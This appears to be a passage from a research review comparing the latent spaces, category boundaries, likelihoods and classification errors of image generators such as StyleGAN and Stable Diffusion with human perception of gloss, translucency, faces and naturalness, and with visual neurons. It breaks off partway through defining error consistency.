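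Ambrogioni (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, found that broad patterns of light and dark become unstable at the critical stage in a large ImageNet model. To test whether this stage affects the final picture, he briefly applied guidance, which pushes the image towards a chosen class. Guidance at the critical stage made the images fit their class better than equally strong guidance at a random stage, for almost all of the ten classes tested. The comparison may overstate the critical stage's effect, since some of the random pushes probably came when the image was still almost pure noise or nearly finished. Ambrogioni calls the changes finite crossovers, meaning they are rapid but not instantaneous, and warns that latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion may behave differently.

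The commitments help explain the boundaries between codes. With a deterministic sampler, two nearly identical starting codes follow nearly identical paths until the middle becomes unstable. If they are on opposite sides of it at that point, they become different kinds of picture. If the sampler adds noise, the noise added around that time can determine the outcome instead. A sharp boundary between starting codes therefore partly reflects how the sampler resolves an image that could still become either kind.

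### Distorted images and the edges of latent space

Some codes produce no recognisable kind of picture. They lie beyond an edge of the latent space, and this edge can be close to ordinary codes. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) looked for such codes in several generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*. They started from random noise and changed each number in the code by at most 1 to find changes that stopped a group of image classifiers from recognising the object named in the prompt. Human evaluators confirmed that 80.7% of the failures in Stable Diffusion 2.1 were real, meaning that the picture, not the classifiers, was at fault.

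Some of the failures were badly distorted images. Liu and colleagues found that the code for each of these images lay in a connected region of codes that gave similar distortions, even with different prompts. They also found codes that gave natural-looking pictures of a typical background without the requested object. These codes were more common in less reliable models. For five object categories especially prone to this error, random codes gave images without the object 2.7% of the time in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% in version 1.5 and 50.5% in GLIDE, an earlier model.

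Liu and colleagues stress that most of these codes are statistically ordinary. Only 12.7% of the codes found in Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed their tests for normally distributed noise. However, the tests check only the mean, variance and overall distribution of the numbers in a code, not their arrangement. Sorting random noise from smallest to largest value would leave all three unchanged, yet produce a smooth gradient that almost never occurs by chance. A search that adjusts thousands of numbers could have created subtler patterns of this kind. Random sampling also produced some distorted images, which is stronger evidence that at least some of these regions are part of the space the model normally uses.

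The distorted images also show a difference between human and machine vision. Liu and colleagues could steer the search towards distorted images that classifiers confidently assigned to a chosen category, although people saw nothing recognisable in them. One such image was a white texture with black spots, a distinctive feature of Dalmatians. Even a classifier designed to withstand image corruption made this mistake. A boundary located with classifiers can therefore be far from the point where people stop recognising the object.

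Following a semantic direction too far can also lead to an edge. A code can have the wrong length, or it can have an ordinary length but an extreme value in one direction. Random codes with 512 numbers nearly all have a length close to √512, or about 22.6. The point halfway between two random codes has a length of only about 16, which is far outside the normal range. Lobashev and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling every code in their planes. But rescaling hardly helps with an extreme value, because a step of 5 at right angles to the original code increases its length only from 22.6 to 23.2. Shen and colleagues had this second problem when they moved face codes too far along an attribute direction.

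The distance to the edge also depends on the direction. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) tests this with a deterministic sampler and a model of small face images. It strengthens or weakens the starting noise along directions ranked by how much the training images vary along them. Changing the noise along the top 50 or 200 directions altered the content of the picture, while changing it along the bottom 200 had almost no visible effect.

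A simplified case explains the difference. If the training images followed a normal distribution, the sampler would multiply the noise in each direction by the standard deviation of the images in that direction. Doubling a noise value of 1 would then move the image by 10 where the standard deviation is 10, but by only 0.1 where it is 0.1. This supports a role for training statistics, as does the correlation between steering limits and the variability of the training images. But real images are not normally distributed, and the published examples do not show how far a face can be moved in a given direction before it stops looking like a face. No study has yet used human judges to measure that distance for many directions.

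### Categorical perception

People tell two stimuli apart more easily when a category boundary falls between them, an effect psychologists call categorical perception. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, trace it to a 1957 study by Liberman and colleagues, who made synthetic speech sounds that changed in equal steps from "ba" to "da". Listeners were better at telling a "ba" from a "da" than at telling two versions of "ba" apart, even when the physical difference was the same. Beale and Keil (1995) made a visual version by blending between the faces of well-known people, such as Kennedy and Clinton.

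*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists three parts of the signature of categorical perception. People's answers switch sharply at the boundary between two categories. They tell neighbouring items apart best near that boundary, and better than their answers alone would predict. Items on opposite sides of the boundary also seem further apart than equally different items on the same side.

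The second part needs a baseline. Suppose that a viewer sees two neighbouring pictures and has to decide which of them a third picture matches. If viewers compared only the category names and guessed when these did not help, they would be right with probability

½ + ½(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of calling the first and second picture a cat. For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the result is 82%. If viewers do better than this near the boundary, they must see more than the names convey.

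Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain the effect as an efficient use of limited precision. Far from a boundary, the exact position of an item hardly matters for deciding its category, but near the boundary a small error can change the answer. They express the cost of imprecision as

½ × average of F_cat/F_code

F_cat measures how quickly the probability of a category changes along the series, and F_code measures how sensitive the neural response is. The cost is low when the response is most sensitive where the category is most uncertain. If the probability of "cat" follows the standard S-shaped logistic curve, F_cat is about 5.3 times as high at the boundary as where the probability reaches 95%. If F_code follows the same pattern, equal steps are √5.3, or about 2.3, times as easy to tell apart at the boundary.

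Artificial networks develop the same effect when they learn categories. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained networks to classify digits, cats and dogs, and the many classes of ImageNet. As images changed gradually from one class to another, the networks' responses changed most near the boundary, especially in deeper layers. CLIP learned from captions, which name categories, so its responses may also change faster near the boundaries between those categories. Some jumps in a map based on CLIP could therefore come from CLIP rather than the images. A lion and a mountain obviously look different, but subtler boundaries would need checking.

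### Comparing the two kinds of boundary

At a generator's boundary, equal steps in the code produce unequal changes in the image, whereas at a human category boundary, equal changes in the image produce unequal changes in what people see. If a lion turned into a mountain in a single step, almost every pixel would change, so viewers would notice even if they had no words for either. Their surprise would therefore not be evidence for or against categorical perception.

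No published study appears to have directly compared boundaries in human perception with boundaries in a generator's output. The closest work is *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), in which people judged synthetic mixtures of images. It also reviews experiments in which human perception changed unevenly along series of faces and three-dimensional shapes, but it does not test whether a generator's output changes unevenly at the same places.

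A direct test would start with a path in latent space between two kinds of picture. Researchers would locate the generator's boundary by finding where equal steps in the latent code change the image most. They would then choose a second set of images along the same path, spaced so that neighbours differ equally in the image itself. Viewers would name each of these images and try to tell neighbours apart. If viewers switched names at the generator's boundary and also discriminated best there, the size of the image change could not explain the match between the two boundaries. The spacing would have to be equal under several measures of image distance, since learned measures may already contain human judgments.

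Such a test requires a generator that produces enough in-between images to fill the series. The boundary between the lion and the mountain would be a poor choice because the pictures change abruptly there, as would any other boundary that a generator crosses almost instantly. Face generators and other smooth models are therefore better suited to this experiment than the model in which Lobashev and colleagues found the sharpest boundaries.

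Even a match would not show where the generator's boundary came from. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* distinguishes two accounts of categorical perception that are also useful here. In one, learning the categories stretches the representation near their boundaries. In the other, breaks in the input impose the categories, whether or not anyone has learned them. For an image generator, captions could teach the categories, and gaps in the training photographs would be the breaks. Retraining or changing the sampler could separate these causes:

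| Cause of the generator's boundary | What should move or remove it | Expected match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the training images | Adding images that fill the gap | Good where people's categories follow the gap |
| Categories named in captions | Captions that divide the same images elsewhere | Good for the categories in the captions |
| Sampler or rounding | Added noise, or more precise numbers | No particular match |

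An abrupt change between a lion and a mountain doesn't show which of the first two causes is responsible, because photographs, captions and people all separate the two. Cases where the three differ would be more informative. For example, photographs show people of every age, but viewers still stop saying "young" at some point. If a generator trained without captions changed abruptly at that point, gaps in the data could not be the reason. Two dog breeds that most people can't tell apart provide the opposite case, because a generator could have a boundary between them that most viewers don't.

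## Latent axes compared with material perception and visual neurons

Researchers have also compared latent codes directly with people's judgments of materials and with the activity of visual neurons. These comparisons are most informative where people make mistakes, because a latent axis that tracked only physical properties would match people's correct judgments but not their errors.

Suppose people sort 100 surfaces into glossy and matte and get 80 right. A model that is always correct agrees with them on those 80, so a model that agrees with them on 90 must share at least ten of their errors.

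### Gloss

People often see a bumpy surface as glossier than a flatter one made of the same material. *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* (Storrs, Anderson and Fleming, 2021) tested whether a generative network would make the same mistake. The study used PixelVAEs, which combine a VAE with a second network that predicts an image pixel by pixel. The training images were 10,000 computer renderings of bumpy surfaces, half glossy and half matte, lit by six real environments. The VAE compressed each image into ten numbers without labels. For comparison, the team trained classifiers to label the same images as glossy or matte.

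Images formed groups by gloss and lighting in PixelVAE's ten-number latent space, but not in the raw pixels. A linear boundary in that space sorted new images with 99.3% accuracy, almost the same as the classifiers' 99.4%. The ten numbers together predicted gloss much better than any single one, so the gloss axis is a mixture of them, just as StyleGAN2's age direction is a mixture of its latent numbers.

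A code's predicted gloss was its distance from the boundary. Twenty people rated 50 new surfaces. Two other groups of 20 compared images from 20 series in which only the height of the bumps changed. The table gives R², the share of the variation in human judgments that each predictor accounts for. A negative value means the predictor did worse than always guessing the average.

| Predictor | Gloss ratings (R²) | Effect of bump height (median R²) |
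|---|---|---|
| PixelVAE | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| True reflectance | 0.73 | Predicts no effect |
| Hand-designed texture features | Below 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Gloss classifier | 0.40 | −1.45 |

The PixelVAE predicted people's ratings better than the true reflectance did, so it must make some of the same errors as people. In seven of the 20 series, people saw the most gloss at a medium bump height rather than the greatest. The PixelVAE correctly predicted whether perceived gloss would rise steadily or peak in the middle for 18 of the 20. The classifier's errors usually went in the opposite direction to people's. It sorted glossy from matte almost perfectly, so the images contained enough information to tell them apart, and people's errors were not simply unavoidable.

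The choice of images probably exaggerates the difference between the two models. Storrs and colleagues chose image series on which the models disagreed, and picked half of them partly because they looked misleading. In another test, 20 people compared 40 pairs of surfaces with the same material but different bumps or lighting. The PixelVAE's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.70, compared with 0.64 for features from an object recognition network. Even this small difference may be exaggerated, because the team chose the pairs to cover the full range of the PixelVAE's predictions.

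Moving latent codes along the gloss axis also changed how glossy the generated images looked to people. Their rankings of the images correlated with the size of the step at about 0.97 for added gloss and 0.9 for removed gloss.

A quirk of the training set probably doesn't explain this result, because networks trained on two other sets of renderings, one with ten new surfaces and 50 new lighting environments, made similar predictions and also beat the classifier. But learning to compress images was not enough by itself, since a simpler autoencoder predicted the ratings less well than the true reflectance did.

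The PixelVAE appears to have learned image features of gloss without fully learning the physics. Its predictions depended on how much of the surface the highlights covered and on their contrast and sharpness. When Storrs and colleagues slid the highlights sideways so they no longer fitted the bumps, predicted gloss did not measurably change. People, however, see a surface as glossy only if the highlights fit its shape.

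### How simple the shared errors may be

Human gloss errors may come from quite simple features. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) rendered 3,888 images by combining 36 shapes, 36 lighting environments and three viewpoints, and analysed gloss judgments from 295 people. People tended to make similar errors. Their judgments correlated with true reflectance at only 0.52, but each person's judgments typically correlated with the average of the others' at 0.86.

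A deep network trained on true reflectance, with many additional images, reached a correlation of about 0.9 with true reflectance but less than 0.5 with human judgments. This supports the argument from shared errors, because the network recovered the physics well but predicted human judgments poorly. A network with a single 15-pixel-wide filter, trained on the human judgments, reached a correlation of 0.65 with them. The filter responded to bright spots with dark surroundings and to diagonal streaks, both common in highlights.

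Shared gloss errors are therefore good evidence against a purely physical account, but weak evidence that a model and people use the same complex process, because any latent space sensitive to highlights could share some of the errors. The single filter does not explain how the PixelVAE learned to make the same errors as people without training on human judgments, but it suggests that the network did not have to learn much to do so.

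It also casts doubt on Storrs and colleagues' suggestion that the PixelVAE failed with misplaced highlights because its training images contained too little information about three-dimensional shape. The single filter has no representation of shape, yet its output fell, on average, when Morimoto and colleagues shifted or rotated the highlights. However, rotating the highlights raised predicted gloss in about 20% of the images.

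The two studies also show how much people's accuracy depends on the images. With one kind of bumpy surface, true reflectance accounted for 73% of the variation in people's ratings, a correlation of about 0.85. With 36 shapes and 36 lighting environments, the correlation was 0.52. A narrow set of images can make people look more accurate than they are, which leaves fewer errors for a model to share.

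### Translucency in StyleGAN's layers

Soap, wax and skin look translucent because light enters them and scatters inside. *Unsupervised learning reveals interpretable latent representations for translucency perception* (Liao, Sawayama and Xiao, 2023) trained a version of StyleGAN2 on 8,085 photographs of 60 soaps. It studied W+, an extension of W in which each of the generator's 18 layers receives its own code of 512 numbers, so the codes for some layers can be changed without changing the others.

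Twenty people viewed 450 short image series in which the codes for some layers gradually changed from one soap's to another's. For each series, they chose the most prominent change from four options: shape or orientation, colour, material, and lighting. They chose shape or orientation about 97% of the time when layers 1 to 6 changed, and colour about 73% of the time when layers 10 to 18 changed. When layers 7 to 9 changed from an opaque soap's codes to a translucent one's, they chose material about 75% of the time. That share fell to about 35% when both soaps were opaque or both were translucent, and people then often chose lighting or colour instead.

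Liao and colleagues found the same layers in a second experiment, in which twenty people rated the translucency of 150 generated soaps. For each layer, they used 1,000 photographs to fit a boundary between the codes of milky and clear glycerin soaps, then measured how far each generated soap lay from it. These distances correlated most strongly with the ratings in layers 7 to 9. Distances from similar boundaries fitted to compressed versions of the raw pixels did not correlate significantly with the ratings. Because three neighbouring layers stood out in two different experiments, the match is less likely to be a chance result of searching 18 layers.

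The separation partly reflects StyleGAN's coarse-to-fine design. Layers 7 to 9 work at 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels, which is fine enough for the soft colour gradients inside a soap but too coarse for sharp highlights. The match with human perception therefore seems to arise because translucency appears at a particular scale in photographs and the network handles scales separately.

The soap study is a weaker test of perception than the gloss study because it measures agreement with people but can't show whether the latent axis repeats their mistakes. That would require measurements of how much light each soap let through, which the photographs didn't come with. The encoder that found the codes was also trained with LPIPS, which brought in some human similarity judgments.

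A smooth axis also doesn't guarantee that a model arranges whole categories as people do. *Material recognition from cross-category morphing* used generative networks to morph images gradually from one material to another. People's judgments changed smoothly along these series, and they still reliably identified the typical examples. But the similarities computed by a self-supervised vision network, trained without labels, did not reproduce the arrangement of materials in people's judgments. Properties such as rigidity were important in people's arrangement, and a picture shows rigidity only indirectly.

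### Single neurons and single latent units

Studies of the brain often predict each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of all the numbers in a model's code. Rotating the code changes the weights but hardly affects the predictions, so this method cannot show whether the model and the brain have the same axes. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, looked for matches between single neurons and single latent units (the individual numbers in a code). They used recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective brain area of two macaques, made as the animals viewed 2,100 photographs of faces, and trained β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs.

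One of the study's measures divides a neuron's strongest correlation with any unit by the sum of its correlations with all units. If a neuron correlates with three units at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If all three are 0.3, the result is 0.33, even though the three units together may predict the neuron well. The β-VAEs scored significantly higher than every alternative, including PCA, ordinary autoencoders and VAEs, a face recognition network and a hand-built model of faces.

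The main measure, alignment, is similarly higher when a regression can predict neurons mostly from one unit each. By this measure, the β-VAEs matched the full set of neurons about as well as small subsets of those neurons did. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment had a correlation of 0.96 with a measure of disentanglement that did not use the neural data.

Alignment fell sharply when Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them. This suggests that the individual axes matter, but the control is imperfect because all the mixing weights were positive. Each mixture was therefore an average over the whole population, and the mixtures would tend to resemble one another. A rotation would have changed the axes without making the responses more alike.

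The matched units covered only part of what the neurons encode, and the hand-built face model explained more of the population's activity. For about 10% of the neurons, a single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 numbers of the hand-built model. Still, the team could reconstruct recognisable new faces from only 12 neurons with a β-VAE, compared with 27 for the ordinary VAE and 30 for the autoencoder.

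The units matched people's names for them less well. When 300 people chose a label for each of 11 units from 17 options, an average of 32.1% agreed, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. The neurons may therefore match axes that are only loosely related to words such as "age" or "gender".

The β-VAEs' diagonal posterior may be one reason for the match, since the neurons may also divide the variation among faces into perpendicular directions of image change. PCA may have scored lower because it uses a single set of directions for all faces. Captions cannot explain the match, because neither the macaques nor the β-VAEs learned from them. The result may not extend to ordinary scenes, because the photographs were all grey, centred, frontal views of faces without strong expressions.

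Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, found that human raters could interpret most of the latent dimensions of a disentangled face model, and that these dimensions predicted human fMRI responses well. Because fMRI measures blood flow over many neurons at once, these data cannot show whether the dimensions match single neurons.

### Predicting brain activity from StyleGAN codes

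StyleGAN's two latent spaces are useful to compare because a code z and the code w computed from it specify the same picture. In *Brain2GAN*, Dado, Papale and colleagues (2024) showed a macaque images made by two versions of StyleGAN and recorded activity at 960 sites in V1, V4 and IT, which are early, intermediate and late visual areas. They fitted regressions to the responses to 4,000 faces and 4,000 varied natural images, then tested the regressions on 100 new faces and 200 new natural images.

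For natural images, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity rose from 0.40 in V1 to 0.47 in V4 and 0.56 in IT. For faces, it was about 0.53 in all three areas. The next table shows standard deviations across recording sites, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Codes compared with w | Faces | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| z | w better by 0.63 | w better by 2.03 |
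| CLIP | w better by 0.73 | w better by 0.29 |
| Middle layer of VGG16, a recognition network | VGG16 better by 0.76 | VGG16 better by 0.58 |

The advantage of w over z is good evidence that W arranges images in a way that better matches visual neurons, since both codes contain what the generator needs to make the image. The comparison with CLIP is less fair. The generator made each image from its w code, so that code described the image exactly, while CLIP had to work from the pixels. VGG16 also worked from the pixels and still did better than w, so generating images is not a uniquely good way to learn brain-like codes. The main results also come from a single animal, so the 960 sites can't be treated as independent subjects.

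Dado and colleagues also reconstructed the images from brain activity, with similar poses, hair and expressions. On every measure, the reconstructions were closer to the originals than randomly generated images were. This resemblance is more informative than the reconstructions' realism, which is weak evidence of a match because StyleGAN turns even a roughly correct code into a realistic face.

Another approach uses a neuron's responses to guide the generator. A search algorithm shows an animal generated images, keeps the codes that make the neuron fire most, varies them and repeats. This requires no regression from codes to neural responses. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* compared such searches in BigGAN, whose latent space is organised around objects, and DeePSim, whose latent space is organised around textures. Searches in BigGAN succeeded more often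 in later visual areas than in earlier ones, while searches in DeePSim succeeded less often. This suggests that neurons in later areas respond more smoothly to changes in BigGAN's codes.

There are still few results on newer generators. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) compared a video diffusion transformer with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched 1,102 three-second videos. It reports that the model matched visual cortex better when generating future video than it did for the video people had observed. This hints that prediction contributes to the match. But the recordings provide one response per brain location for each whole video, so they cannot show how the match develops from moment to moment.

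### Odd-one-out choices

The evidence from diffusion models is less favourable. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million human choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person saw three objects and chose the odd one out. The team passed the same photographs through three versions of Stable Diffusion. In each set of three, they treated the two photographs that produced the most similar internal activity as the pair and the third as the model's odd one out.

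At their best layers, the Stable Diffusion models matched people's choices 43.3% to 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The highest achievable score is about 67.2%, a limit calculated from 25 answers to each of 1,000 trials. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses the same limit. Stable Diffusion closed only 29% to 36% of the gap between guessing and this limit. Networks trained only on ImageNet did about as well, although Stable Diffusion was trained on a far larger and more varied dataset.

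The layer that matched best was in the second half of the network, which restores the image's resolution, rather than at the bottleneck, where Kwon and colleagues found semantic directions. A study that examined only the bottleneck would have underestimated the match. Most concepts were easiest to read from the same later layer, but red, green and yellow were easier to read from layers nearer the network's input and output.

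Much of the remaining match may come from text. When Linhardt and colleagues gave the model each object's name, its agreement with people stayed stable even when noise hid most of the photograph. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) traces most of the information about human attribute ratings to CLIP, the model's text encoder. Abstract attributes could be predicted more accurately than physical ones, which is surprising for a model that makes pictures of physical objects.

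The low scores are compatible with the studies of gloss and translucency because the tasks differ. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) argues that the odd-one-out task encourages people to compare objects by meaning instead of appearance, which favours models trained with captions or class labels. A latent space could order surfaces by gloss as people do and still fail to group a violin with a drum as musical instruments.

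### What a fitted map can hide

Linhardt and colleagues also fitted a map that multiplies each code by a matrix and adds a constant, chosen to improve agreement with people. Such a map can reverse a model's choice. Suppose a code contains brightness and a number that separates animals from vehicles:

black cat = (−3, 1), black car = (−3, −1), white cat = (3, 1)

The cosine similarity is 0.8 for the two black objects and −0.8 for the two cats, so the model picks the white cat as the odd one out. If the map divides brightness by ten, the similarity becomes about −0.83 for the black objects and 0.83 for the cats, and the model picks the car. The map gives more weight to information about animals that was already present.

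A good score after fitting therefore shows that a code contains the information people use, and a good score before fitting shows that the code already weights that information much as people do. The fitted map can be very flexible, since a layer with 1,000 numbers needs a matrix of a million weights. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that fitting such maps to human choices made different vision models much more alike. Before fitting, the correlations between their patterns of image similarity were typically 0.2 to 0.5. A researcher who compares only the fitted versions may be unable to tell which model resembles people.

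Fitting raised Stable Diffusion's agreement substantially, but only to slightly above that of similarly fitted models trained on much less data, and still below that of models trained to match images with text. The original arrangement of the codes is therefore not the only reason for the low scores, although a nonlinear map might recover more.

### Images that make models disagree

Even without a fitted map, ordinary test images can fail to distinguish very different models. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six face models with judgments from 864 people, who ranked pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. Two of the models were VAEs, one trained on photographs and the other on computer-generated faces. Another learned to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting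 behind each computer-generated face. All six shared a basic network design, and the team chose which layer of each model to use by testing layers on other participants' judgments.

On randomly chosen frontal faces, no model predicted people's responses significantly better than any other. Guo and colleagues then created pairs of faces on which the models disagreed as much as possible. On these pairs, the VAE trained on photographs did clearly better than the VAE trained on computer-generated faces, even though the test faces were computer-generated. The difference was about as large as the difference between correlations of 0.30 and 0.48. Because the two VAEs had the same design and training objective, this is strong evidence that the training images affect how well a latent representation matches human perception.

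The model that learned to recover shape, texture, pose and lighting also did well, even though it was trained only on computer-generated faces. When the faces in each pair had different poses, it and the VAE trained on photographs were the two best models on the specially created pairs. On randomly chosen pairs of realistic faces made by StyleGAN3, however, a network trained to identify people in photographs did best. For frontal faces, all six models fell short of the agreement among people, and the gap was wider on the specially created pairs.

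## Model losses and decisions compared with human judgments

Researchers can also compare a generator with people by using its outputs instead of its codes, which avoids having to choose a latent space. They can check whether images that are more probable under the model also look more natural to people. They can also use the generator to classify images and see whether it makes the same mistakes as people.

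### Likelihood and plausibility

The probability a model assigns to an image mostly tracks how simple the image is, rather than how plausible it is. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) starts from a known example, in which models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. The paper reports the same pattern in many kinds of model. Separately trained autoregressive, flow and diffusion models often agree on which images are most probable, and these images tend to have smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas.

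*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training sets contained no cartoons. For one set of face images, the log-probability was 97% correlated with the amount of information in the image, as measured by its compressed file size. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found the same bias in a closely related type of model and corrected for it by dividing its scores by a power of the file size.

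The link with file size follows from information theory. An ideal compressor needs −log₂ p(x) bits for an image x, so more probable images compress to smaller files. But the most probable image need not be typical. For example, a code of 512 independent standard normal numbers has a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2). The density at the all-zero code is e²⁵⁶ times that at a typical code, which has a length of about √512. Yet random draws almost never land near zero, because far more codes have roughly the typical length. Similarly, a blurry picture can be more probable than any single sharp photograph, even though sharp photographs as a group are much more common.

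### Pairs of images that differ in one detail

Comparing two images of nearly equal complexity largely avoids this problem. Taiki Fukiage made such comparisons in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, using 16 image generators and nine video generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image.

For the first set of images, Fukiage took 140 portraits and flipped the eyes and mouth upside down in place. Fukiage showed each original and its altered version both upright and inverted, which gave 280 pairs. The second set had 288 pairs of computer-rendered scenes. In a third of them, two objects swapped shadows, and in another third, two objects swapped reflections. In the rest, Fukiage mirrored the central object so that its shading no longer matched the lighting. All these edits rearrange existing parts of the picture, so they barely change its colours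 or level of detail.

People rated the naturalness of each image from 1 to 5. After Fukiage removed inconsistent raters, 143 people remained for the faces and 105 for the scenes. To get each model's loss L, Fukiage added noise to an image at 50 or 100 levels, with 20 random draws at each, and averaged the squared error of the model's denoising predictions. A lower loss roughly corresponds to a higher probability. With R as the average human rating, the two quantities for each pair are

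model difference = L(altered) − L(original)

human difference = R(original) − R(altered)

Suppose a cluttered scene has a loss of 0.30 and a plain scene has a loss of 0.10, which rises to 0.12 when its shadows are swapped. Judged by raw loss, the plain scene with swapped shadows would seem more plausible than the intact cluttered scene. The rise of 0.02 in the plain scene's loss isolates the effect of the shadows.

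The table shows how strongly the model measures correlated with human ratings. The "within conditions" correlations exclude average differences between conditions, such as upright and inverted faces.

| Measure | Faces | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of single images, median generator | −0.09 to 0.24 | −0.20 to −0.15 |
| Loss difference, median generator | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Loss difference, best generator | 0.84 | 0.64 |
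| Loss difference within conditions, median generator | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Loss difference within conditions, best generator | 0.53 | 0.62 |

The loss differences correlated positively with the ratings for all 25 generators in both sets. But much of the 0.84 correlation for faces comes from the large difference between upright and inverted faces. The 0.64 correlation for scenes is more impressive because it hardly depends on differences between conditions, although the typical generator did much worse.

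The loss is not a general measure of how natural an image looks, and two control experiments show why the edits had to preserve complexity. Fukiage tested five pixel-space models on CSIQ, a standard collection of distorted photographs with human quality ratings. When the distortion was added noise, the loss rose as people judged the damage to be worse. The loss fell for blur, compression and reduced contrast because these distortions make an image simpler. Deleting a shadow from a rendered scene also lowered the loss in all five models, although it made the scene physically impossible.

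### Errors that people overlook

In the Thatcher illusion, which Thompson described in 1980, people find flipped eyes and a flipped mouth grotesque in an upright face but hardly notice them when the whole face is upside down. To compare people with generators, Fukiage divided each average difference by its standard deviation over all face pairs. For people, the effect of the flipped features was 2.73 in upright faces and 1.09 in inverted ones. For the five generators that best matched the ratings, the median effects were 2.44 and 0.91.

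Training statistics are a likely cause, because photographs usually show faces upright. Models trained only on ImageNet also showed the effect, so it does not require captions or a special collection of faces. People also mostly see upright faces, so the same kind of experience could explain the illusion in both people and models. Training a generator on randomly rotated photographs would test this. If the statistics are responsible, the generator's loss should rise equally for upright and inverted faces.

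In the rendered scenes, the generators' losses also largely matched what people notice and overlook. On a comparable scale, giving a teapot the shadow of a teapot turned another way had an effect of 1.46 on people's ratings. The same change to a torus knot, a tangled loop without an obvious front, had almost none. Mirroring the shading had an effect of 1.81 for a sphere and 0.01 for the knot. The amount of visible change does not explain the match, since standard measures of image difference gave high values for the altered knots.

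An ideal detector of physical errors would also respond to the knots, so the generators seem to share people's tolerance for shadows that are hard to check. This supports the statistical explanation of lighting.

People and generators differed most clearly on reflection colour. People found a reflection markedly unnatural even when its hue was only 18 degrees away from the object's on the colour circle. The human effects were 1.73 for a cube and 2.05 for a ring, compared with generator medians of 0.48 and 0.43. When the reflection had the opposite hue, the generators' effect for the cube rose to 2.48, close to the human 2.25. People apparently treat any visible colour mismatch as an error, while the loss grows with the size of the mismatch. Larger models responded more strongly to altered reflections overall, but their responses were no closer to human judgments of which ones looked wrong.

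### Generators and vision encoders

Fukiage also tested 12 vision encoders, networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 that convert images into features but do not generate images. Their score was the distance between the features of the original and altered images. The median correlation for the five best encoders was 0.66 for faces and 0.49 for scenes, compared with 0.82 and 0.60 for the five best generators.

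The comparison gives the encoders an advantage because Fukiage used human ratings to choose each encoder's best layer. The generators have a different advantage, since a loss difference can show which version of an image is less probable, while a distance shows only how much the image changed. The typical generator scored 0.33 for scenes, well below the best encoders. For reflections, the encoders explained more of the ratings that the generators missed than the other way round. So the best generators contain information about naturalness that feature distances don't capture, but the ability to generate images does not guarantee a better match with human judgments.

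The human ratings may also measure something narrower than everyday naturalness. The instructions described the kinds of alteration to expect and showed examples, so raters were partly searching for known errors. For the direction of light, 36 of 52 participants were excluded because they failed the consistency check. Including them lowered the median correlation with the generators only from 0.28 to 0.26, so the exclusions probably did not create the correlation.

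Agreement with human judgments was highest at intermediate stages of denoising. For all 25 models on the scenes and 20 on the faces, it peaked earlier than the overall size of the response to the alterations. Fukiage suggests that the intermediate stages determine the picture's layout and context, while later ones add fine detail that raises the loss without improving agreement.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

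A text-to-image model can classify a photograph without further training. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three such models, Imagen, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Parti. For the two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to an image and let the model remove it once for each possible class, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer is the class y with the lowest average value of

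w‖x − x̃(y)‖²

Here x is the original image (or its VAE latents in Stable Diffusion), x̃(y) is the reconstruction for class y, and w is a weight that depends on the noise level. Parti is an autoregressive model, so it gives a probability for each class directly. Each comparison uses the same image with different prompts, so the image's complexity mostly cancels out, as it does in Fukiage's pairs.

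Jaini and colleagues used 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, for which 90 people had already given 85,120 answers. They compared people and models on accuracy, shape bias and error consistency.

Researchers measure shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog covered in clock faces. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a model gives the shape on 30 of 100 pictures, the texture on 10 and something else on 60, its shape bias is 30/40 = 0.75. Answers that match neither are excluded, so a model can have a high shape bias and still be wrong most of the time.

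Error consistency measures whether a model and a person fail on the same images more often than chance would predict:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp)/(1 − p_exp)

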